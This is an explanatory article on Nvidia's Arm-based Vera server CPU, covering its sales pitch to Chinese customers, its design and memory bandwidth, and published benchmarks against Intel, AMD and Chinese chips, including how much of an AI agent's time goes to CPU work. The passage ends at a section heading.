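# How Nvidia's Vera CPU competes in China against Intel, AMD and domestic chips

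## What Vera is and why Nvidia offered it to Chinese buyers

Vera is a central processing unit (CPU) for data center servers. Nvidia, the American company best known for the chips that train and run AI models, launched it in March 2026. It has 88 processor cores, called Olympus, which Nvidia designed itself. Vera uses the instruction set of the British company Arm, whereas Intel and AMD, the two largest makers of server CPUs, use x86. Nvidia sells Vera both with its AI chips and on its own. The company told customers in China in June 2026 that they could begin placing orders, according to Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026). Vera competes there with Intel, AMD and several Chinese chip designers.

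### What a CPU does beside a GPU

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits AI models, because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs are poorly suited to programs whose next step depends on the result of the last one. A CPU has far fewer cores, from a handful to a few hundred, but each is fast at this kind of work and can run a different program.

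GPU servers therefore also contain CPUs. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, a CPU receives it from the network, splits the text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model works on, and passes them to the GPU. The GPU computes the tokens of the answer, and the CPU turns them back into text and sends it to the user. Engineers call a CPU in this role the host. Many other servers have no GPU and use only CPUs to run databases, websites and company accounts.

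The CPU package sits in a socket on the server's main board. The industry describes servers by their number of sockets, so a two-socket server holds two CPUs.

### Why an x86 program does not run on Arm

An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can execute and the bit pattern for each one. Programmers usually write in a language such as C instead of writing these patterns themselves, and a program called a compiler translates their code into a file of instructions for one particular instruction set.

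The same command looks different in the two instruction sets. To add two numbers that the chip already holds, a compiler for x86 can produce a two-byte instruction, 01 D8 in hexadecimal. A compiler for 64-bit Arm produces a four-byte instruction, 0B010000. If an Arm chip received the x86 bytes, it would process them as part of a different command or as an invalid one. This rarely happens in practice, because the operating system checks a label in the program's file and does not start a program built for another kind of processor.

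A company that moves from Intel or AMD to Vera therefore needs Arm versions of its software. If it has a program's source code, it can recompile the program and test the result. If it bought the program, it needs the supplier to provide an Arm version. Scripts in languages such as Python are easier to move because an interpreter runs them, so only the interpreter and any compiled libraries need Arm versions. Translation software can also convert x86 instructions while a program runs, but this makes the program somewhat slower. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said software compatibility was one reason early Chinese interest in Vera might not lead to large-scale use.

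### Why AI agents need CPUs

The CPU does only a small share of the work in running a chatbot. Its share is larger for an AI agent, which carries out a task itself by running code, calling other programs and querying databases.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge the wrong tax. The model, running on GPUs, reads the relevant files and writes a corrected version. A CPU then sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copy of the shop's code, so that the agent's mistakes cannot damage anything outside it. There, the CPU compiles the code, starts a test database and runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail, so the CPU sends the error messages back to the model, which writes a second version for the CPU to test. A hard bug may take dozens of rounds.

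NVIDIA describes the same loop on its product page for Vera racks and says a large installation has thousands to millions of sandboxes, often with a CPU core for each. Some of these sandboxes are used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. For coding tasks, a CPU has to run every attempt to check whether it succeeded.

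How much a faster CPU helps depends on how the time divides. Say that the model needs 20 seconds to write each version and the CPU needs 40 seconds to build and test it. Nvidia advertises Vera as up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 chips on such work. At that speed the 40 seconds shrink to 22 and the whole round from 60 seconds to 42, so the agent finishes about 1.4 times as fast. If the tests took only 5 seconds to begin with, the round would go from 25 seconds to just under 23, and few people would pay for the difference. (These timings are made up for illustration.)

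Nvidia also argues that faster CPUs keep expensive GPUs from sitting idle. This is probably true of some training runs, where the next step has to wait for the slowest sandboxes. The argument is less convincing for a service with thousands of users, because the GPUs can work on another agent's request while the first agent's tests run. In such a service, faster CPUs mostly shorten waits.

AI agents add to the demand for computing. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, chief executive Jensen Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI. His estimate covers both GPUs and CPUs, which Nvidia sells.

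### From Grace to Vera

Vera's predecessor, Grace, is also an Arm chip and dates from 2021. Nvidia has sold it mainly as the host for its own GPUs, although it also offered a module of two Grace chips without a GPU. Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs by the end of May 2026, and in August it reported Grace revenue of more than $5 billion over the preceding twelve months. It therefore had experience with server CPUs when it launched Vera, but much less experience selling them to customers who wanted a standalone CPU.

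NVIDIA (2026) launched Vera at its conference in San Jose on March 16, saying it was twice as energy-efficient as traditional CPUs and 50% faster. It listed Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies, among the cloud providers that planned to deploy the chip. Nvidia said Vera was already "in full production" and that systems would follow in the second half of the year.

NVIDIA (2026) announced full production for a second time on May 31 in Taipei, so that date tells us little about when production began. By then Nvidia had raised its claim for Vera's speed to 1.8 times that of x86 CPUs and narrowed the date for systems to the fall. ByteDance was still on the customer list but Alibaba no longer was, and Nvidia gave no reason. We can't infer much from these lists, because the same document places ByteDance among the customers "exploring" Vera, those "planning to adopt"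 it and those "planning to deploy" it, and none of these phrases amounts to an order.

Reuters reported on June 12, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had told Chinese clients to expect Vera as soon as August, somewhat earlier than the public date. Nvidia declined to comment, and Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond, so the account of the pitch comes only from unnamed sources. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had begun shipping Vera to lead partners. She named Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI, said Amazon's cloud would follow that quarter, and did not mention any Chinese company.

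### Two-socket servers and racks of 256

Buyers can get standalone Vera chips in two main forms. The smaller is an ordinary server with one or, more often, two sockets, from manufacturers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. A two-socket model has 176 cores and up to 3 terabytes of memory. Air cooling is enough, and the operator can set each chip's power limit between 250 and 450 watts. A company can install one in an existing data center, test its software on it and return it if the results are disappointing.

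The larger form is a complete rack, a cabinet that holds 256 Vera chips and their networking. It has 22,528 cores, and Nvidia advertises more than 22,500 sandboxes running at once, or one per core. At the power limits just given, the processors in a full rack would draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts. Air can't comfortably remove that much heat from a single cabinet, so the rack is liquid-cooled throughout, and the building has to supply the cooling. In November 2026 Nvidia added a 192-chip variant for scientific computing.

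Nvidia presents the 256-chip rack as a companion to its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 of its newest GPUs with Vera chips as hosts. The CPU rack runs the sandboxes, and the GPU rack next to it runs the model. The CPU rack loses much of its appeal in China, where hardly any Nvidia GPUs arrive, even older ones. The smaller two-socket servers look like the natural starting point for a Chinese customer, and the one order plan that Reuters described in June was for more than 300 of them. But Chinese buyers may have to wait, because the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Reuters, expected most early Vera chips to go into racks and the two-socket servers to reach volume later.

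### The competitors

Intel's Xeon server CPUs were for many years the default choice in data centers almost everywhere, including China. AMD's EPYC server CPUs also use the x86 instruction set, so most programs written for a Xeon run on them unchanged.

China has several designers of its own, and they do not share one instruction set:

- Huawei, the telecommunications company, makes the Arm-based Kunpeng.
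- Phytium also designs Arm processors, chiefly for government and state-owned customers.
- Hygon sells x86 chips that grew out of a design it licensed from AMD.
- Zhaoxin makes x86 chips as well, with technology from the Taiwanese company VIA.
- Loongson has developed an instruction set of its own, LoongArch.
- Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designed the Arm-based Yitian for Alibaba's own cloud.

Vera is easier to adopt for Chinese companies that already run Kunpeng or Yitian servers, because they have done part of the work of moving to Arm. Alibaba, which Nvidia had named as a customer in March, also has an Arm server chip within its corporate group. Nvidia needs buyers like Alibaba. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, argued that Vera can challenge Intel and AMD only if cloud providers adopt it at scale. China has few large cloud providers,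 and Alibaba and Huawei are two of them.

### Why Nvidia turned to China with a CPU

Nvidia offered Vera to Chinese customers because its GPU business in China had all but vanished. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's market share there had effectively fallen to zero, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and Beijing pressed Chinese firms to buy domestic ones. The following month, Kress warned that Nvidia needs access to China to remain competitive (Fortune, 2025). The H200, an older GPU that Washington had agreed to license to about ten Chinese firms, was supposed to reopen the market, but none had arrived by June 2026.

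Nvidia did later ship a few H200s to customers based in China, but Kress said in August that these had made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the quarter to July 26. NVIDIA (2026) put that revenue at $89.0 billion, so the H200 shipments brought in less than $890 million. The company's forecast for the next quarter assumed no data center computing revenue from China, and so did the one it issued in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia probably counts standalone CPUs as data center computing, in which case it was not relying on Vera sales in China either.

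A CPU offered Nvidia a way back into the Chinese market because US export controls restrict CPUs less than GPUs. AI agents were also raising demand for server CPUs, and Intel and AMD were struggling to meet it.

Nvidia may not have needed the money. Reuters reported in June that the company expected $20 billion from Vera by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027. In August Kress gave about the same figure for demand across all of Nvidia's server CPUs, which would include Grace, and expected CPU revenue to more than double the following year. Kress also said that supply would limit the whole company until at least early 2028. With supply that short, Nvidia can sell most of what it makes without China. The pitch makes more sense as an attempt to keep Chinese cloud companies as customers. Otherwise, they might build their data centers without any Nvidia chips and have little reason to return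 if the GPU restrictions ever ease.

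## What the design documents predict

Nvidia described Vera's design in a July 2026 white paper, which GamesBeat reproduces in *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. The chip has relatively few cores, but each one is fast and has a lot of memory bandwidth. This should suit programs in which each step depends on the last, and programs that read large amounts of data. It is less clear how much AI agents would gain, because researchers disagree widely about how much of an agent's time is spent on the CPU.

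### The Olympus core

A core's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia built Olympus to complete more instructions per cycle.

The Olympus core decodes up to ten instructions per cycle. To sustain that rate, it needs a steady supply of the right instructions, but programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on an earlier result. Python's interpreter, for example, reads a script one command at a time and jumps to the routine for each. A branch predictor picks the most likely path so that the core can start on it immediately. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards that work. Olympus has a neural predictor for the hardest branches and can follow two jumps per cycle.

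The core then searches a long queue of decoded instructions for any it can run while others wait for data. It has eight units for simple arithmetic, two for slower operations such as division, four for branches, and six vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The vector units are only 128 bits wide, compared with 512 bits in AMD's server cores and Intel's fast cores. The design is therefore less promising for heavy numerical work than for ordinary code.

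Olympus also loads data before a program needs it. This is easy when the data are stored in order, but harder when, for example, a program follows friendships on a social network, because it has to read a friend's ID number from one list before it can look up that friend's record in another. Nvidia's graph prefetcher detects this pattern, reads ahead in the list of ID numbers and loads the records early.

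Nvidia says Olympus completes 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle as the core in Grace. Speed also depends on the clock rate, which ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* pointed out Nvidia had not disclosed. A core that completes 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle as a rival, but runs at 3 GHz instead of 4 GHz, is only about 1.13 times as fast. The design also doesn't show how well a buyer's own software will run, and that software may exist only for x86.

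### Two threads per core

Each Olympus core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, which gives Vera 176 threads. While one thread waits for memory, the other can use the idle parts of the core. Many x86 server chips also run two threads per core.

The drawback is interference. If two customers' sandboxes share a core and one starts compiling a large program, it fills the core's queues and caches, and the other customer's tests take longer.

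Nvidia's "spatial multithreading" divides more of a core's resources between its two threads than conventional chips do, so that each thread has its own part. The operator can choose between one fast thread per core and two slower, better isolated ones. An x86 core can also execute instructions from both threads in the same cycle, and it already splits some of its internal queues between them, so Nvidia exaggerates the difference when it calls the threads of conventional chips "time-shared". Vera's threads also still share the chip's largest cache and its memory. Vera's performance may well be more predictable when both threads are busy, but only tests can show by how much.

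Vera's second thread per core is an improvement on Grace. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) doubled the number of coding tasks on a server from 64 to 128. The average time to run a command rose 1.53-fold on a 64-core Xeon and 1.94-fold on the 72-core Grace. Grace's single thread per core probably explains much of the gap.

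### Caches and the on-chip network

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a core would otherwise have to fetch from main memory. Each Olympus core has 64 kilobytes of cache for instructions, 96 kilobytes for data and another 2 megabytes for both. All 88 cores share a third-level cache of 164 megabytes. The largest Xeon 6 and EPYC chips have much more, according to Tom's Hardware, so some programs that fit in their caches will not fit in Vera's.

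Nvidia counters that its cache is easier to reach. The cores and the shared cache sit on a single piece of silicon, joined by a network that carries 3.4 terabytes per second. AMD builds its chips from many smaller pieces called chiplets, and a core that needs data from another chiplet's cache has to fetch it across the package. Nvidia measured up to 50% less delay between cores on Vera than on an x86 chip. A two-socket Vera server also presents its memory to software as two regions, compared with up to 32 on a large x86 server, so programmers have less to tune.

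Using a single piece of silicon also has drawbacks. Chipmaking machines limit how large the piece can be, and a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. AMD can add chiplets instead, which is one reason it can offer 192 cores. Nvidia concedes in the white paper that chiplets can work well for clouds that rent out a processor in small portions. This is a problem for Nvidia in China, where it needs cloud providers as customers, although those companies also run large programs of their own.

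### Memory bandwidth per core

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops, on removable modules. A chip can have up to 1.5 terabytes of this memory and move 1,200 gigabytes per second (GB/s). That is about 13.6 GB/s for each of its 88 cores, which Nvidia rounds up to 14.

AMD's EPYC 9755 has 128 cores and twelve memory channels. In the system that Nvidia used for comparison, each channel made 6,400 million 8-byte transfers per second, or 51.2 GB/s. Twelve channels give 614 GB/s, or 4.8 GB/s per core. Intel's Xeon 6980P has the same number of cores and channels, so it has the same bandwidth per core with the same memory. It also supports faster modules, called MRDIMMs, at 8,800 million transfers per second.

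| Processor | Cores | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 1,200 | 13.6 |
| EPYC 9755 | 128 | 614 | 4.8 |
| Xeon 6980P, standard DDR5 | 128 | 614 | 4.8 |
| Xeon 6980P, MRDIMM | 128 | 845 | 6.6 |

By this arithmetic, a Vera core has 2.8 times the bandwidth of an EPYC 9755 core. Nvidia advertises more than four times, based on its own measurements of 12.7 GB/s per core for Vera and 3.1 GB/s for an x86 chip. If that chip was the EPYC 9755, it reached 65% of its peak bandwidth, while Vera reached 93%. The advertised ratio depends on how well Nvidia set up the x86 machine, so I am wary of it.

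 The ratio of the peaks does not have that problem.

Part of Vera's lead in memory bandwidth per core also comes from having fewer cores. AMD sells a 64-core EPYC with the same twelve memory channels, which gives 9.6 GB/s per core.

The extra bandwidth helps when many cores read large amounts of data at once. For example, a core adding up a billion 8-byte sales figures per second needs 8 GB/s. Vera can supply that to all its cores at once, and the two 128-core chips can't. Graph searches and many scientific simulations have similar needs. Compilers and web servers gain much less because most of their data is already in the caches. Even a data-heavy program may gain little, since Nvidia measured only a 1.2-fold lead on the analytics database ClickHouse.

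### How much of an agent's time goes to the CPU

The strongest support for Nvidia's view of agents comes from Raj and colleagues, who work at Georgia Tech and Intel and name no funder. They ran five kinds of agent on two servers, one with a Xeon and a mid-range Nvidia GPU, the other with Grace and an H200. An agent that answered questions from a 115 GB document collection spent 81 to 83% of its time searching on the Xeon server and up to 89% on the Grace server. A coding agent spent 25 to 38% of its time running code on the Xeon server and up to 65% on the Grace server, where the faster GPU finished the model's part sooner. These examples are demanding; the document search, for instance, was exhaustive, while many commercial systems take shortcuts.

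Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found much lower figures in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with two open-weight models on five sets of tasks. Tools took only 2 to 29% of the time, and the models took the rest. The tool share was highest on research tasks in which the agent mostly fetched web pages, which a faster CPU does little to speed up. On coding tasks it reached about 18%. AMD and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, supported the study, and Souvik Kundu of Intel co-wrote both this paper and the one by Raj and colleagues. AMD and Intel sell CPUs and would benefit from higher figures, so their involvement is unlikely to explain the low ones.

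The CPU's share of a coding agent's running time depends heavily on whether start-up is counted. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 coding runs on a desktop computer. The model took 40 to 45% of the time, starting the sandbox and the agent took 31 to 48%, and the tools took 13 to 24%. An operator could probably avoid much of the start-up time by preparing sandboxes in advance. The researchers name no funder.

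Other results fall in between. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), local tools took 39% of the time in coding, 62% in document search and about 10% in web search. Chang, Zhou and colleagues found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) that tools and their environments took about as much time as the model, or more, in five of ten applications. The paper's co-authors include researchers at Alibaba and ByteDance, two companies Nvidia has named as prospective Vera customers.

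The next table applies Nvidia's advertised 1.8-fold speedup to some of these shares. The calculation is generous because it shortens all tool time by that factor, even though tools also wait for disks and networks.

| Agent | Study | Time in tools | Speed-up of whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, H200 | Raj and colleagues | 89% | 1.65 |
| Coding, H200 | Raj and colleagues | 65% | 1.41 |
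| Coding | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% | 1.21 |
| Coding | Yuan and colleagues | 18% | 1.09 |
| Data analysis | Yuan and colleagues | 4% | 1.02 |

Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, tested how much a faster core shortens the CPU's part of agentic tasks. At Brown University, they replayed 39 recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop chip, changing one setting at a time. Raising the clock rate 2.2-fold made the CPU's part only 1.15 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight agents at once. This suggests that the clock rate affects roughly a quarter of the CPU time with one agent and a little under half with eight. If a core 1.8 times as fast sped up only that portion, the CPU's part would run about 1.12 times as fast with one agent and 1.26 times as fast with eight. Olympus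 could do better, because its caches and prefetchers also shorten waits that a higher clock rate does not.

Doubling the memory speed changed the lone agent's median time by only about 1%. Vera's bandwidth could still help under heavier loads, because even at the lower setting the agent had 38 GB/s to itself, eight times an EPYC core's share when all 128 cores are busy. The researchers did not repeat the memory test with eight agents.

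A faster CPU would also help some tool calls far more than others. In *TraceLab* (2026), calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of the tool calls by Anthropic's Claude but 92% of its total tool time. Vera could save a lot of time on those calls if they are mostly long builds and test runs, but not if they are mostly downloads.

### A few fast cores or many slower ones

Vera has 88 cores, so each must be about 1.45 times as fast as a core in a 128-core chip to match that chip's total output. Suppose a test run takes 10 seconds on a Vera core and 14.5 seconds on the slower one. With every core busy, both chips finish about 8.8 runs per second, but a developer who uses Vera gets each result 4.5 seconds sooner. An agent that does thirty runs in sequence finishes more than two minutes earlier. A company that runs a million independent jobs overnight gains nothing, because the two chips have the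 same total output. To match a 192-core EPYC, each Vera core would have to be 2.2 times as fast as an EPYC core.

Vera seems to be near this break-even point. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia estimates only 3% more total throughput for two Veras than for two EPYC 9755s. Buyers who want fast cores can also stay with x86, because AMD sells EPYC models that run at up to 5.0 GHz, compared with 4.1 GHz for the 9755.

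Power follows the same pattern. At its maximum of 450 watts, Vera uses 5.1 watts per core, while the 500-watt EPYC 9755 uses 3.9. Memory narrows the gap, since Nvidia says Vera's memory uses 30 to 40 watts and a large set of conventional memory uses well over 100. Operators can also limit Vera to 250 watts, but Nvidia gives no speeds for that setting. The white paper doesn't include prices either, so a buyer can't use it to work out which chip does more work for the money.

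Some operators may care more about memory capacity than about core speed or core count. The agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used only 8 to 13% of one core on average, but their memory use could peak at 2 to 4 GB. A fully equipped Vera has about 17 GB per core, enough for four to eight such agents, whereas Nvidia's figure for a full rack assumes one agent per core. Running several agents on each core would save money, but agents that were busy at the same time would slow each other down.

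### Vera without Nvidia's newest GPUs

Vera connects directly to Nvidia's newest GPUs through NVLink-C2C, which carries 900 GB/s in each direction (1.8 TB/s in total) and lets the CPU and GPU use each other's memory. Chinese buyers who cannot get those GPUs have to connect others through PCI Express, the standard slot for cards in a server. With an H200, a full-width slot carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, a fourteenth as much.

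The difference matters most when a GPU runs out of memory. A model stores working data for each conversation, and many simultaneous agents can produce more than the GPU can hold. When this happened in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the GPUs had to recompute lost data, and their text generation speed fell by up to 66%. An operator can move the data to the CPU's memory instead. Moving 9 GB for each of a hundred agents takes one second over Nvidia's link and 14 seconds over PCI Express.

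Sandboxes need the link much less, because the commands, files and error messages they exchange with the model are small and usually travel over a network. Databases and websites that use no GPU don't need it at all. In a two-socket server, the link also connects the two Vera chips to each other.

Without the GPU link, Vera can still connect to Nvidia's GPUs through PCI Express, as Intel's and AMD's server CPUs do. Nvidia offers a system that connects eight of its newest GPUs to Vera this way. Losing the link therefore does not put Vera behind Intel and AMD, but it removes a reason to choose Vera over an x86 chip.

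Slower GPUs also make a fast CPU less valuable. In the coding tests by Raj and colleagues, a CPU 1.8 times as fast would make the whole task about 1.4 times as fast with the H200 but only 1.13 to 1.2 times as fast with the weaker GPU, although the two servers also had different CPUs. A Chinese company that runs its models on slower chips would therefore benefit less from Vera than an American company with Nvidia's latest GPUs.

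## Benchmarks against Intel and AMD

Published benchmarks largely confirm that Vera has fast cores and far more memory bandwidth than the Intel and AMD chips tested, as its design suggests. But its cores are only slightly faster than AMD's fastest from 2024, and AMD's 2026 generation, Venice, beats Vera in AMD's own tests.

### The Phoronix test of May 2026

Phoronix, a website that tests hardware running Linux, published the first outside results on May 26, 2026. Larabel (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, compared a single Vera chip with several Intel and AMD servers. Larabel ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, and Nvidia limited them to the kinds of work it built the chip for. He had one day with a pre-production system, and Nvidia did not allow him to monitor power or clock rate, according to Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*.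 But Nvidia did not write the tests, which were a small subset of those Larabel already ran on other servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*.

Averaged over all the tests, Vera was 63% faster than Grace, 10% faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. Phoronix uses geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme results, but a very high result can still raise the average well above Vera's relative speed in most tests.

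Tom's Hardware noted that Vera did not win most of the tests outright, and that its 10% average lead over AMD's EPYC 9575F came partly from very strong results in three of them: a numerical test in the Lua language, the ClickHouse database and a set of Java programs. Vera will probably be about as fast as the EPYC for a company that runs nothing similar.

Vera's most useful result for coding agents was compiling the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix had recorded in that test. NVIDIA says this was twice as fast per core as a 128-core chip, which means the 128-core chip took about 27 seconds. Vera also led by nearly 20% per core in file compression with 7-Zip, but Vera and the EPYC chips each won some video encoding tests, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*. The EPYC 9575F beat Vera per core in compiling gem5,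 a program that simulates processors.

### Speed per core

The three chips have different numbers of cores, so the averages are a poor measure of per-core performance. A rough correction is to multiply Vera's score relative to a rival's by the rival's core count, then divide by Vera's 88. By this estimate, Vera's per-core performance is about 0.80 times the EPYC's (1.10 × 64/88).

| Rival | Cores | Vera's speed, whole chip | Vera's speed, per core |
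|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 72 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| EPYC 9575F | 64 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 1.55 | 2.25 |

By this calculation, a Vera core is 20% slower than a core in the fast EPYC and more than twice as fast as one in the Xeon. Both figures are probably too extreme, because the correction assumes that every test keeps every core busy. If a test can use only 32 cores, the rest sit idle on each chip. Vera's 1.55-fold lead over the Xeon is then also its lead per core, but the correction inflates it to 2.25-fold. In the same test, the correction would turn Vera's 10% lead per core over the EPYC into a 20% deficit.

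Some of the tests seem to have left cores idle. HotHardware reported that a single Vera matched or beat servers with two x86 chips, but two EPYC 9575Fs should be about 1.8 times as fast as one Vera if a program uses all their cores.

### Nvidia's claim of 1.8 times

NVIDIA announced its 1.8-fold figure five days after the Phoronix results appeared, without describing a test. On the product page for the Vera rack, NVIDIA says "up to" 1.8 times and lists compiling code, running Python tools and analyzing software as the workloads. It compares Vera with a "latest generation x86 CPU" but doesn't say which one. The white paper also gives a 1.8-fold gain for reinforcement learning, but the only support Cozma and Lam found for it was an unlabeled graphic.

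The 1.8 figure may well be accurate for some program and some x86 chip. Vera averaged 1.55 times the Xeon 6980P's performance in the Phoronix test, so individual results of 1.8 would be unsurprising. Against the EPYC 9575F, 1.8 would be far from typical. The difference matters for agents because a coding agent that spends 39% of its time running tools would finish only 1.04 times as fast if those tools sped up by just 10%.

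### The SPEC CPU 2026 results

Nvidia's white paper of July 2026 has better-documented results from SPEC CPU 2026, an industry consortium's benchmark suite that many large buyers refer to when they ask for bids. The suite's "rate" test runs copies of the same program on all of a server's threads and measures how much work the server finishes. Nvidia published results only for the integer half of the suite, which leaves out heavy numerical work.

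A server with two Veras scored 925, 3% more than the 898 scored by one with two 128-core EPYC 9755s. Vera's lead per core was 1.5-fold, with 5.3 points to the EPYC's 3.5. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia compiled the programs for both with the same free compiler, GCC 15.2. Vera also won every integer test when each chip ran a single thread. ServeTheHome estimated that it would still have won them all against an EPYC with a 20% higher clock rate.

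Nvidia compared Vera with AMD's EPYC 9755, which made Vera's lead per core look large. AMD also sells chips with faster cores and chips with more cores, but Nvidia didn't compare Vera with those. Patrick Kennedy's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework*, published by ServeTheHome, uses the official scores that companies submit to the consortium for review. In these, the EPYC 9575F reaches 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, which cuts Vera's lead to 6 to 10%. This comparison is also a better guide than the 0.80 from the Phoronix averages, because the rate test does keep every core busy.

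Scores also depend on the compiler. Official results for two EPYC 9755s exceed 1,000 points, at least 8% more than Vera's score, because AMD's own compiler produces faster programs for its chips than GCC does. ServeTheHome, which works with both AMD and Nvidia, considers testing with either compiler legitimate. GCC seems fairer for agents, since they mostly compile code with it today. The official scores are more relevant to a company that tunes a few large programs for its own servers. Vera has no official score yet, and tuning could raise its results too. Nvidia now says that optimizing software for Olympus can improve performance by up to 39%, according to *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* (Shilov, 2026).

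The white paper also reports a test of PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Vera ran it 29.3 times as fast with 32 cores as with one, while the EPYC's speedup was just over tenfold. Olympus has a prefetcher for this kind of program, so the result shows Vera close to its best.

### Tests with power measurements

In October 2026 Phoronix tested a two-socket Vera server on scientific programs, this time recording power and clock rates. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that Vera had the best geometric mean, ahead of pairs of EPYC 9575Fs, EPYC 9755s and Xeon 6980Ps. Its advantage was largest in programs that depend on memory bandwidth, even though the Xeons had the fastest type of memory they support.

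The test also revealed Vera's clock rate, which Nvidia had not disclosed. Vera typically peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 GHz, compared with 3.9 for the Xeon, 4.3 for the EPYC 9755 and 5.0 for the EPYC 9575F. At those speeds, an Olympus core has to complete about 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle as an EPYC 9575F core to keep up with it.

The two Veras drew 842 watts on average. Two EPYC 9755s drew about the same, two EPYC 9575Fs slightly more, and the two Xeons nearly 1,000 watts. The Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, above their combined limit of 900, so either the limit allows short bursts or the sensor also measured the memory's power. On these programs Vera did more work than the EPYC 9755 for roughly the same power, a clear advantage that comes entirely from its higher speed.

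On November 16, Nvidia made a larger claim based on its own tests with OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids. It reported 1.9 times the performance of x86 and 2.4 times the performance per watt. If both figures are right, the x86 system used about 1.26 times as much power as Vera (2.4 divided by 1.9). In the Phoronix test, the EPYC 9755s used no more power than Vera, and the Xeons used less than 1.2 times as much. Memory, which needs less power in a Vera server, could account for the rest of the difference, although Nvidia has given two figures for Vera's memory, under 30 watts and about 50. The "2x" in the headline of Nvidia's announcement is easier to believe than 2.4, at least for simulations that move a lot of data, but neither figure applies to a web server.

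### The Bristol measurements

The most detailed outside study comes from the University of Bristol, which runs a supercomputer built on Grace. In *NVIDIA Vera*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) tested an early engineering sample of Vera against 96-core EPYC and Xeon chips rented from Amazon's cloud, compiling everything with GCC. Vera was 1.89 times as fast as Grace across a range of scientific programs, and faster than both x86 chips in most of them.

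They measured memory bandwidth with STREAM, a benchmark that reads and writes arrays too large for the caches:

| Processor | Cores | Measured bandwidth (GB/s) | Per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 1,088 | 12.4 |
| Xeon 6975P-C | 96 | 553 | 5.8 |
| Grace | 72 | 449 | 6.2 |
| EPYC 9R45 | 96 | 332 | 3.5 |

Per core, Vera had 3.6 times the bandwidth of the EPYC. The rated peaks of Vera and the EPYC 9755 suggest a ratio of 2.8, while Nvidia advertises more than four. The Bristol result makes Nvidia's figure more credible, because an EPYC with fewer cores, set up by someone else, also fell well short of its rated memory bandwidth. However, the researchers did not know the amount or speed of the memory Amazon had installed, and a better-equipped EPYC might do better. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, also measured a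 large lead for Vera over a server with two Xeon 6 chips.

Moore and colleagues also found weaknesses. Vera's vector units are narrow, so it trailed Intel and AMD in a few programs that do a lot of arithmetic on little data. It had the longest delay of the four chips when a program accessed unpredictable locations in main memory. It came first in every test in a NASA benchmark suite except one, which solves equations with irregularly scattered data.

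How quickly cores exchange data depends on how many are involved. AMD groups its cores by eight, and passing data between two cores in the same group took about 27 nanoseconds. Between groups, it took 130 to 244 nanoseconds. On Vera, it took no more than 77 nanoseconds between any two cores. This probably explains the results of a test by Redpanda, a software company that plans to use Vera and whose benchmarks Nvidia approved. ServeTheHome reported that Vera moved data between cores more slowly than its rivals when only a few cores took part, but was well ahead with 64.

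ServeTheHome points out that a typical agent sandbox uses one to four cores, which fit inside one of AMD's core groups if the operating system places them sensibly. Vera's uniform delays between cores therefore help large databases and simulations more than they help sandboxes.

Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, from late October, put Vera at the top in Python, which many agent tools use. It also noted that no standard benchmark yet runs an agent from start to finish and isolates the CPU's contribution. Compiling code and running Python are reasonable substitutes, but they leave out the waiting for disks and networks that takes up much of an agent's tool time.

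### AMD's estimate for a whole rack

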